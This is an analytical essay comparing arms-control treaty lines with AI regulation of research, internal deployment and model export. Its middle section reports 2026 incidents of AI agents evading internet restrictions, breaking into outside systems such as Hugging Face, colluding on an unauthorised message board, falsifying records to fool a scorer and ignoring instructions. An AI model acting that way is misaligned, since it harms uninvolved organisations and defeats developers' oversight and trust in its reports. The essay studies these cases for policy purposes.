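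Agreed Statement D also fits the narrow reading better. It calls the future devices "ABM systems" and "components", the terms Article V uses, and its opening words refer to Article III, which deals with fixed sites. The treaty let both sides develop new devices at fixed land sites, so the drafters could foresee new inventions without permitting tests in space. The statement was not redundant when the negotiators agreed on it, because they had not yet settled the wording of Article III. It also specified that a new device would count if it was "capable of substituting for" one of the traditional components.

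The history of the talks also suggested that the ban covered new technologies. In September 1971 the American negotiator Sidney Graybeal asked his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Karpov, whether the ban on mobile systems covered "any type of present or future components", and Karpov agreed that it did. Sofaer replied that Karpov might have been thinking only of better radars and faster interceptors. But for years before 1985 American presidents had sent Congress annual statements that applied the ban to new technologies, and the chief of the Soviet general staff published the same view in June 1985, four months before McFarlane spoke. Irish reports Rhinelander's further argument that in 1972 the Soviet Union was strongest in existing missile-defence technology and the United States in inventing new kinds, so it is hard to believe that Moscow gave up its own advantage permanently and left the American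 one alone.

The narrow reading was clearly stronger, but the treaty's wording left room for another. Irish favoured the narrow reading, yet he thought it odd that the negotiators had not chosen plainer words, such as a definition covering any system "whether based on current or new physical principles". He relied instead on the treaty's purpose, arguing that a permanent agreement meant to end an arms race could hardly succeed if it covered only the technology of 1972.

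### How the dispute ended

Congress settled the matter in practice through funding. In 1987 it passed a measure by Senators Sam Nunn and Carl Levin that limited SDI tests to those the Defense Department had described as complying with the narrow reading, and it kept similar limits in later years. The Senate was also defending its own role. In 1972 officials had told senators that the treaty banned the development of space-based lasers, and Sofaer had to withdraw his claim that the hearing record supported him. He then argued that such explanations did not necessarily bind a president. When the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in May 1988, it attached a condition forbidding future presidents to reinterpret that treaty in ways that contradicted what officials had told the Senate.

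The first Bush administration kept defending the broad reading, though by 1990 the United States had run no test that relied on it. The Clinton administration abandoned it in 1993 and told the Senate that Article V applied to all technologies. No court ever ruled on the question. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Article XV allowed either side to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Supporters of withdrawal objected to the limits on testing as well as deployment. The Heritage Foundation's *How the ABM Treaty Obstructs Missile Defense* stressed that Article V prohibited "even the development and testing" of mobile systems.

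Engineers had meanwhile found that they could do a lot under the narrow reading. It banned devices that could replace a radar or an interceptor but allowed those that only assisted one, which the negotiators called adjuncts. The Defense Department used this distinction when it planned a space laser experiment named Zenith Star. The laser would have been bright enough to destroy an ordinary missile hundreds of kilometres away. Officials argued that it still could not replace an interceptor, partly because its batteries would last half an hour and then need a day to recharge. They also argued that firing it at rockets would not count as a missile-defence test, partly because the targets would be accelerating downward, not upward.

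A rival could not have checked the batteries from a satellite. The negotiators had drawn the line at a visible stage, which left laboratory work unrestricted but also gave each side a reason to design field tests that fell just short of what was forbidden. Brent Scowcroft, later national security adviser to the first President Bush, proposed a better check for any planned test: "Would we raise objections if we saw the Soviets conducting the same test?"

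### Purpose in the Biological Weapons Convention

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans developing or possessing biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a government cannot justify producing tonnes of them on the same grounds. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

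Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't mention research. A 1969 British draft would have banned research aimed at producing the forbidden agents, but the negotiators left this out of the final text. Studies of how a germ infects people can help someone make either a vaccine or a weapon, and the early experiments may be identical. The omission kept medical research unrestricted. It also left "develop" undefined, so a reader has to use the type of agent, the amount and the apparent purpose to judge whether a study has become development.

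Three secret American projects, which the New York Times disclosed in September 2001, show how hard that judgment can be. The CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs because it feared that such weapons were for sale. The Pentagon assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same, and used it to make harmless organisms. It was also planning to reproduce a genetically altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to learn whether the American vaccine worked against it.

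The US government said all three projects were defensive and therefore lawful. Doctors and soldiers cannot prepare for a weapon they don't understand. The details also supported the claim that the work was defensive. The bomblet had no fuse and carried no dangerous germs, the factory made nothing harmful, and a vaccine test would need only a small amount of the new strain.

Critics, including former American arms control officials, thought the bomblet, at least, had broken the treaty. The treaty exempts protective work in its paragraph on germs and toxins but not in its paragraph on weapons, so on a strict reading no good purpose can excuse building a device for spreading germs in war. Lawyers in the Clinton administration had disagreed about the bomblet for this reason. The government argued that a replica without a fuse, which nobody intended to use, was not "designed" for hostile purposes.

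The wording can be read either way, though the defence is much weaker for the bomblet than for the factory or the planned vaccine test. Critics also asked, in a version of Scowcroft's check, how Washington would have reacted if Iraq had secretly done the same work. It would probably have alleged a weapons programme. They also complained that the United States had left the projects out of the yearly biodefence declarations that the convention's members had agreed to exchange. Those declarations are a political commitment, so an omission would not in itself breach the convention. Members can consult one another about such suspicions, but no international body ruled on the three projects.

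The Soviet Union had already shown the main weakness of a ban based on purpose. For almost two decades after signing the convention, it ran an enormous germ weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian pharmaceutical work. The buildings, fermenters and scientists looked much like those of a real drug company. Outsiders who suspected the truth could not convincingly prove what the work was for until participants defected.

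### Listed research in the Iran deal

The July 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, six major powers and the European Union expressly limited research. The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was a political commitment and not a treaty, although the UN Security Council endorsed it. Iran was developing better centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the form needed for reactor fuel or, at higher levels, bombs. The deal's drafters cared about this research because a limit on the number of centrifuges would achieve little if each one became far more productive. Iran claimed that one experimental model, the IR-8, would do more than twenty times the work of its standard machine.

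The deal therefore specified which centrifuges Iran could experiment with and at what scale. For ten years Iran could test only four advanced types with uranium. It could run up to ten IR-4 machines together but only a single IR-5, and it had to wait eight and a half years before testing groups of up to thirty of the two most advanced types. After each test, Iran had to recombine the enriched uranium with the waste, so that it could learn from the experiments without producing usable material. Iran could also design new centrifuges on a computer without permission. To build a prototype for mechanical testing during the ten years, it needed approval from the Joint Commission, on which all the participants sat.

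In Section T of the deal's first annex, which dealt with weapon design, Iran undertook not to design, develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. The section also restricted explosive systems that detonate at many points at once, certain high-speed cameras and X-ray equipment for studying explosions, and neutron sources driven by explosives. The Joint Commission could approve the detonation systems, cameras and X-ray equipment for non-nuclear uses, such as mining or industrial research, but the section made no such exception for the computer models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, concluded in December 2015 that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009.

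A list like this avoids most arguments about the purpose and stage of the work. If inspectors had found a working simulation of a bomb, Iran could not have defended it as only theoretical. But in 2017 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said that the agency's tools for checking Section T were limited because the section, unlike other parts of the deal, did not require Iran to make declarations or grant access. Russia maintained that the agency had no role in checking it.

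The limits on Iran's centrifuge research were much easier to check, because inspectors could count machines in a known building, but they lasted only as long as the deal held. The United States withdrew in 2018, and in September 2019 Iran announced that it would stop observing its limits on research and development. Britain, France and Germany later complained that Iran was gaining irreversible knowledge from its advanced machines. Engineers still know how to build better centrifuges after their country dismantles the machines or ships its enriched uranium abroad.

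### Chemical weapons, peaceful reactors and simulated explosions

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also forbids "developing" weapons and bases its ban on purpose, but it adds limits on quantity. For the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents, a country may hold no more than one tonne, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine without declaring it. Larger amounts require the government's approval and a declaration, and a research facility outside the country's one main permitted plant may not make more than 10 kilograms a year. With these limits, small laboratories have much less paperwork and inspectors can check measurable quantities, but 100 grams of nerve agent can still kill many people.

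Article IV of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as a country respects the treaty's bans, including the one in Article II on making nuclear weapons. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that he thought building a prototype bomb would count as manufacture, and that earlier work might too if the facts showed that its purpose was to acquire a bomb. He said that enriching uranium under inspection for a peaceful programme would not count. The Article IV right therefore covers most of the steps towards a weapon, which is why the powers negotiating with Iran needed a separate deal to restrict its centrifuge work.

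The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has still not entered into force, bans every nuclear explosion but does not mention simulation. The United States has since spent heavily on supercomputers, giant lasers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, to maintain its weapons without exploding them. During the negotiations, India objected that the nuclear powers would go on refining their arsenals in this way. The objection had merit, because simulation is most useful to a country that can check its results against past explosions, and the United States had carried out more than a thousand. The drafters accepted this advantage for the leading powers in return for a ban that seismometers could help enforce, because explosions are much easier to detect than calculations.

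### Applying the lines to software

A limit based on an observable stage of work would suit the largest AI training runs best, because they need data centres that outsiders can see and whose electricity use they can estimate. Smaller experiments don't have these visible signs. Engineers test a missile defence outdoors against a moving target, whereas a developer can test an AI model on the computers that trained it. An AI treaty could still say that development begins when a model leaves the laboratory for "field testing", but another government might have no way to tell when that happened.

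Reaching a given stage of development also gives less warning with software than with weapons. The ABM Treaty's drafters wanted years to pass between the first visible sign of a national missile defence and its completion, and building the large radars accounted for much of that time. A developer that has finished training a model can copy the weights to another data centre in hours, if it already has the machines to run them.

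An AI treaty would face almost the same problem that the phrase "currently consisting of" caused in the ABM Treaty. If negotiators defined a forbidden AI system by its present ingredients, such as a particular kind of neural network, a laboratory could claim that a new design fell outside the treaty. A definition by function, such as the ability to break into protected networks without human help, would be more durable, but the parties would have to agree on how to measure that ability, much as the two superpowers had to agree on what "tested in an ABM mode" meant.

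A rule for software can easily refer to purpose, but purpose is very hard to prove. In biology, quantity provides a clue, since testing a vaccine doesn't require a tonne of anthrax. Quantity doesn't help with AI, because the same set of weights can serve a million peaceful users or one attacker. Finding software flaws to repair also takes the same skill as finding flaws to exploit, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose to examine. A test of purpose works better for narrow systems. If a laboratory trained a model specifically to make viruses more contagious, its choice of training data and its written instructions to staff would be evidence of intent, provided someone could obtain them.

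Section T is the closest precedent for software, because it forbids a kind of computation by name. An AI agreement could similarly list forbidden activities, such as training a model to copy itself onto other people's machines. But nuclear weapon designers have worked on the same basic problems since the 1940s, so the drafters of Section T knew what to list. An AI list may omit the method that matters most, because no one has invented it yet. Section T also named cameras, explosives and neutron sources, which gave inspectors a chance of discovering a secret design programme from its equipment even if they never found the code. The nearest equivalent in AI research is the advanced chip, but laboratories use the same chips for permitted work.

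An agreement on AI could limit the computing power a laboratory may use for experiments, just as existing agreements limit amounts of nerve agent and numbers of test centrifuges. Small projects could then proceed without a declaration, as small chemical laboratories do. But a fixed computing limit would allow more capable AI each time researchers improved their methods, while a hundred grams of a nerve agent is as deadly today as it was in 1997.

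## Where does AI research end and deployment begin?

Deployment of most products starts when customers can use them. A drug treats no patients while it is still in the laboratory, but an AI model under development can already write software, run experiments and operate other programs, the same work customers would pay for. Its developer can use it for this work months before release, or without ever releasing it. A rule that applies only once the model has an outside customer does not cover this internal use.

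Developers deploy unreleased models internally and also run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. In either case, the model may run as an agent, a program that works through a task by itself using software tools.

### How much research AI already does

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

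In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security noted that a person had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

The companies reported all of these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The share of code that models write is also a poor measure of the share of research they do, because deciding what to test is usually harder than programming the test. But even if the true figures were half as high, unreleased models could be doing a lot of skilled work that a law would probably classify as research.

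### Experiments that reached outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its products have because it wanted to know what the models could do before choosing safeguards for release. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got around that restriction. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for help with their test.

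Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced how the attack grew. Two of them work at METR and one at Redwood Research, which both study AI risks. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade them, and many had been given unsolvable tasks by mistake. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and were not paid, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

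Most of the activity came from a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule covering only models served to outside customers would not have applied to it. A rule that also counted internal use as deployment might have missed it too, because OpenAI was testing the model rather than using it for its own work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, and the copies being tested were not serving customers either.

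OpenAI's disclosure of the attack led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of the company's models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that helped run the tests, had left them connected. One model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. The third stopped after concluding that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

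The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. A deployment rule would probably not have applied here either, because Irregular, the outside firm involved, was helping to test the models rather than using them as a customer.

On 20 September an agent got around the restrictions during an OpenAI training run, before any test of a finished model and before deployment in any ordinary sense. While looking for information about the writer of a blog post, it found a gap in the network controls that let it send questions to a public chatbot. It caused no reported damage, but OpenAI had argued that the run was safe on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer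 acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

A case closer to the line between research and deployment involved an unreleased OpenAI model available only in-house. OpenAI told the model to report some results in the company's internal Slack, but it followed a benchmark's public instructions and submitted its work to the benchmark instead, IT Brief UK reported. OpenAI halted access to the model and later restored it with restrictions. A rule covering internal deployment would apply to that in-house access, though OpenAI could still call the task an evaluation.

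The public record of such cases is probably incomplete. OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that its agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in 2026, according to Nolan (2026).

### What the laws count as deployment

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the Act, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party. Giving an outsider access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count, so Irregular's tests would not have been deployment.

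SB 53 deals with internal use separately. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review their safeguards before they use a model "extensively" in-house, but the Act does not define that word. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

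Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The summaries are due every three months by default, and the office keeps them confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish the assessments, but legislators removed that requirement. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

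It is debatable whether the July intrusion was a reportable "critical safety incident" under SB 53. The Act's definition covers loss of control over a model if this causes death or injury, but the intrusion caused neither. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and that about 7 per cent of the evaluated transcripts contained small falsifications. However, the agents wrote in their reasoning about fooling the automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff.

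New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 treated a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except in training, development and evaluation. Under that wording, an unreleased model that wrote its developer's payroll software would have counted as deployed, but the agents in OpenAI's July test would not. Later amendments replaced much of the text with wording modelled on California's, so New York probably now treats internal use as a risk to assess rather than as deployment. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

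In the European Union, the AI Act's exclusion for research ends when a company places a model on the market or puts a system "into service", which the Act defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, therefore argues in a legal memo that the exclusion covers only the period before any deployment, internal or external. It concedes that this is less certain for general-purpose models, because the rules for them refer to the market.

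The European Commission's guidelines partly fill that gap by listing ways of placing a general-purpose model on the market. Freshfields notes that these include using the model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* counts a financial firm's own model as placed on the market if staff rely on it to advise clients, even if the clients never use it themselves. It does not count a company's model that only helps employees draft internal reports.

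A model that helps build its successor falls between these examples. The successor will be a product, and if the older model does a quarter of the research, one could call it essential to that product. The developer could reply that the product runs without the older model after training. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is outside the Act. The advice is sensible, but the Commission wrote its test with services in mind, and no court has applied it to research.

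The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) reaches further into development. Companies can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also agree to run lighter tests at points they can define by the amount of computation, who has access, or what the model can do with its tools. The code depends on the Act, though, so it does not apply to a purely internal model that the Act does not cover.

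### The argument over internal use

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues for regulating internal deployment. It describes two main dangers. First, if a company uses its models to speed up its own research, people may lose control of the process, and a model with harmful aims could influence its successors before outsiders know it exists. Second, a company could gain enormous economic or political power from models that nobody else has, without the public or the government noticing. Apollo points out that in other hazardous fields, such as work with dangerous germs, safety rules apply long before there is a product to sell.

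The 2026 incidents support part of this argument, because they happened during internal tests and harmed uninvolved organisations. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise calls for safeguards that address risky internal uses as well as public releases. The incidents do not show that any model influenced its successor or that a company gained political power. Both dangers remain predictions, though self-directed research makes the first more plausible. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, list the full automation of AI research among the problems California still has to address.

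Developers have a good reason to resist a law that would require release safeguards for every internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI both explain that they test models without these safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do. With the safeguards on, a test might record that a model refused to attack a system when the developer needed to know whether it could. Developers can also argue that early access lets their staff find faults before customers do, and that detailed reports on unreleased models could expose trade secrets.

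The need to test without safeguards does not justify a general exemption. A model that has written a company's code for six months is no longer mainly being tested. Even for tests, Anthropic accepts that removing safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Its argument therefore supports requiring developers to isolate tests properly and allowing them to remove safeguards inside the isolated system. Confidential reports, such as California's, largely resolve the more reasonable worry about trade secrets.

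Anthropic's draft federal bill would create only a narrow power to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a judge could block a model's release or use at the Commerce Department's request if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Because the bill covers use as well as release, it could apply to a model used only inside the company. But none of the disclosed incidents caused damage on that scale, and a judge might not have considered such damage foreseeable before the July test.

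### Five criteria and four hard cases

To find a better boundary between research and deployment, a drafter could consider a model's purpose, its users, its connection to outside systems, the scale of its use, or whether its effects can be reversed. Each criterion seems reasonable for a chatbot with a million subscribers, but four less obvious cases test these criteria better.

In a limited research preview, a company lets a few hundred chosen outsiders try an unfinished model. In a red-team test, specialists look for dangerous behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute ran such a test on GPT-5.6 Sol with a live internet connection. The model took two unsanctioned actions and registered accounts with outside companies along the way. OpenAI reported that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. The remaining cases are a model that stays in-house and trains its successor,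 and a university that puts a model's weights online for other researchers.

The table shows whether each criterion would count the case as deployment.

| Criterion | Research preview | Red-team test with internet access | Model that trains its successor | Academic release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose other than research | unclear | no | no | no |
| Use by outsiders | yes | no, if testers are exempt | no | yes |
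| Connection to outside systems | if the model has online tools | yes | no, if isolated | depends on each user |
| Large scale | no | only with many agents | yes | no |
| Effects that cannot be reversed | unclear | unclear beforehand | unclear | yes |

Purpose does not separate research from deployment. The people in charge of all four activities, including the company that hopes to sell its preview model next month, could honestly say they were doing research. A rule based on purpose would also weaken as models took over more research, because more of their work would qualify for the exemption.

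Use by outsiders is the easiest criterion to apply. A company's accounts and contracts show who can use a preview, and anyone can see that weights are online. The criterion works even if only 200 people have access, so it should remain part of the definition of deployment. However, it doesn't cover what a model does inside the company, and it needs an exception for testers, worded carefully so that a company can't call every early customer an evaluator.

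The criterion of connection to outside systems covers the red-team test and best fits the 2026 incidents. It would have to depend on whether a model can reach those systems, rather than on whether its developer allows it to. OpenAI believed in July and September that its agents were isolated, and Anthropic believed the same of its models, so a rule based on permission would have exempted all of them. Under a rule based on actual access, however, a developer may not learn that the rule applies until the agent has got out. The rule would therefore also have to require developers to check the isolation before each run and report any failure. Missile defences under the ABM Treaty differed in this respect, because a government had to decide to take a device into the field.

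Scale is the only criterion that covers an isolated model training its successor. California already refers to "extensive" internal use, but a workable rule needs a number. The share of research that a model leads is a poor basis for one, because the company decides what "leading" means. Computing time is easier to measure. For example, 10,000 agents running for ten hours each work 100,000 hours, about as many as 50 full-time employees work in a year. The July test would probably have exceeded such a limit before any agent escaped, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. A small test with one very capable agent would not exceed it, so scale cannot replace access as a criterion.

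Reversibility is a poor way to define deployment because nobody can say in advance whether a red-team test will have irreversible effects. A company can shut down a preview or delete a successor model, but it cannot make an outsider forget what a model taught them or undo a theft of data. Reversibility is more useful for deciding when a rule should apply. A developer cannot recall weights once others have copied them, so any review has to come before the release. A regulator could let a company begin a preview and step in if problems appear.

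A definition of deployment therefore needs to cover users, access to outside systems and scale. A model would count as deployed if outsiders could use it, if it could act on systems outside its developer's control, or if the developer used it internally above a set amount of computing time. Under this definition, OpenAI's July test would have counted as deployment from its launch if the computing limit were low enough. Anthropic's tests would have counted as soon as the faulty setup gave the models internet access. The training run of 20 September would have counted only because of the gap in its network controls. Without that gap, the run would have remained research, however capable the resulting model was.

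## When does publishing a method or releasing a model count as proliferation?

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability, or the means to build it, to more actors. A laboratory can contribute to it by publishing a method, letting strangers use a model or posting the model's weights, even if it sells and ships nothing. No international agreement in force treats any of these acts as AI proliferation. Export controls come closest, because governments have long required licences to export knowledge as well as goods. In June 2026 the United States applied them to particular AI models for the first time.

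### Knowledge as an export

The US Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, through its Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The blueprints of a controlled machine tool are technology, as is an engineer's spoken explanation of how to build one, and emailing the blueprints abroad is an export.

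A company can also export technology without sending it abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes a rule under which releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Californian company that shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer on its staff may need the same licence as if it had emailed the designs to China. The rule does not cover releases to American citizens or lawful permanent residents.

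Two exclusions keep most science outside the regulations. The first covers unclassified technology or software that has been published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. A journal article or an open website is enough, and so is submitting a manuscript in the hope of publication. The second covers fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as long as the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A university group that plans to publish a new training method can therefore discuss it with foreign students, but a company that keeps the same method as a trade secret cannot rely on either exclusion. Even then, the company needs a licence only if the method is controlled.

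Publishing can remove an item from export control. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption software but not of printed books. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, exported the book legally and scanned it into a computer abroad. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Whether it also covers model weights is less clear, because people cannot learn ideas by reading billions of numbers.

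Export rules generally exclude published material, but governments can make exceptions. The Commerce Department still controls certain computer files for making firearms even if someone posts them online, and American law treats some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created. No such exception covers AI methods, so a laboratory that publishes a way to train models with a tenth of the computation does not break any American export rule.

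### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The main international agreement on dual-use exports is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and has 42 member states, including the United States and Russia but not China. Its members make a political commitment to control agreed lists of items, each under its own law. The lists exclude basic scientific research and technology in the public domain.

In 2013 the members tried to control a kind of software that depends heavily on research. They were worried about companies that sold hacking tools to repressive governments. They listed the systems for creating, operating and delivering "intrusion software", along with the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself, which runs on a victim's device.

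Security researchers objected in 2015 when the Commerce Department proposed an American version of the export controls on intrusion software. Researchers who find a flaw in a program often have to show the manufacturer how an attacker would exploit it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. If the manufacturer was abroad, they might have needed a licence to report the flaw. The United States renegotiated the controls with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyberattacks.

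The members meant to restrict a trade but nearly restricted the work of protecting people from it. The same problem arose in 2026, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed over whether an AI model that found software flaws was helping attackers or defenders.

### When a paper needed an export licence

The Dutch government has applied export controls to a scientific paper. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air. Ferrets catch influenza much as people do, and H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Fouchier wanted to publish the work in the American journal *Science*.

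The government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the manuscript outside the European Union, because EU export rules covered the virus and the technology for producing it. He applied under protest, the government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper that June. Erasmus then went to court to establish that it had never needed a licence.

In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It read the exceptions narrowly because the rules were meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons. The court held that the work had a practical aim and so was not basic scientific research. It also held that the exception for public information did not apply, because although Fouchier had used known techniques, his combination of them and its result were new.

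In July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled that judgment on procedural grounds. It held that Erasmus had no legal interest in the case because Erasmus had received the licence it asked for. The court did not decide whether a paper can be an export, so neither side has a binding precedent.

The district court's reasoning still matters because it shows what happens if the exclusion covers only information that is already public. A new result is unpublished when its author sends it to a foreign journal, so publishing it for the first time can require a licence. The American rule avoids this by treating submission to a journal as publication. A European AI laboratory would face Fouchier's problem only if the EU put training methods on its control list. The laboratory might then struggle to claim that its work was basic research, since most work on training has the practical aim of a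 better model.

The licence did little to stop the knowledge from spreading, because anyone could read the method once the government had approved publication. A licensing system can delay a paper or keep it secret, but it cannot limit a published paper to responsible readers.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The United States issued its first export control on AI models themselves in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export control. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send abroad the weights of the most advanced "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, with exceptions for low-risk destinations. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the law firm Faegre Drinker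 explains. The bureau worried mainly about theft, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere at once.

The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. It also required no licence for open weights, which the bureau said was consistent with its general practice. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a customer in Brazil, but not to post them online for anyone to download.

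Exempting open models had little immediate effect, because no leading open model was near the threshold. Meta had trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, then among the strongest open models, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, because anyone could download the open model instead of stealing the closed one. As open models improved, this second exemption would have covered more closed models.

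Companies never had to comply with the rule, because in May 2025, days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it and would not enforce it. The formal repeal came much later. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the replacement, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule removed the entry for model weights and focused on access to advanced chips.

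### The order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and it gave that version only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

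Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

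The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company that it needs a licence without first making a general rule. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China. An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that allows a licence requirement if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

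The regulation fits poorly with an order that covered every foreigner in the world. A Canadian accountant using Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet, for example, has no evident link to Chinese military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

### Was access an export?

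The Commerce Department treated a customer's remote use of the models as a "release" of technology. A customer sends a question to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, but not the weights or the code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely in this way is not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power.

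*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers two narrower theories. The first is that the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained the information needed to build a hacking tool. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all use by foreigners only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute. The second concerns the model's weights, which are the clearest example of technology in the ordinary sense. Customers never receive the weights, but some of Anthropic's foreign engineers may.

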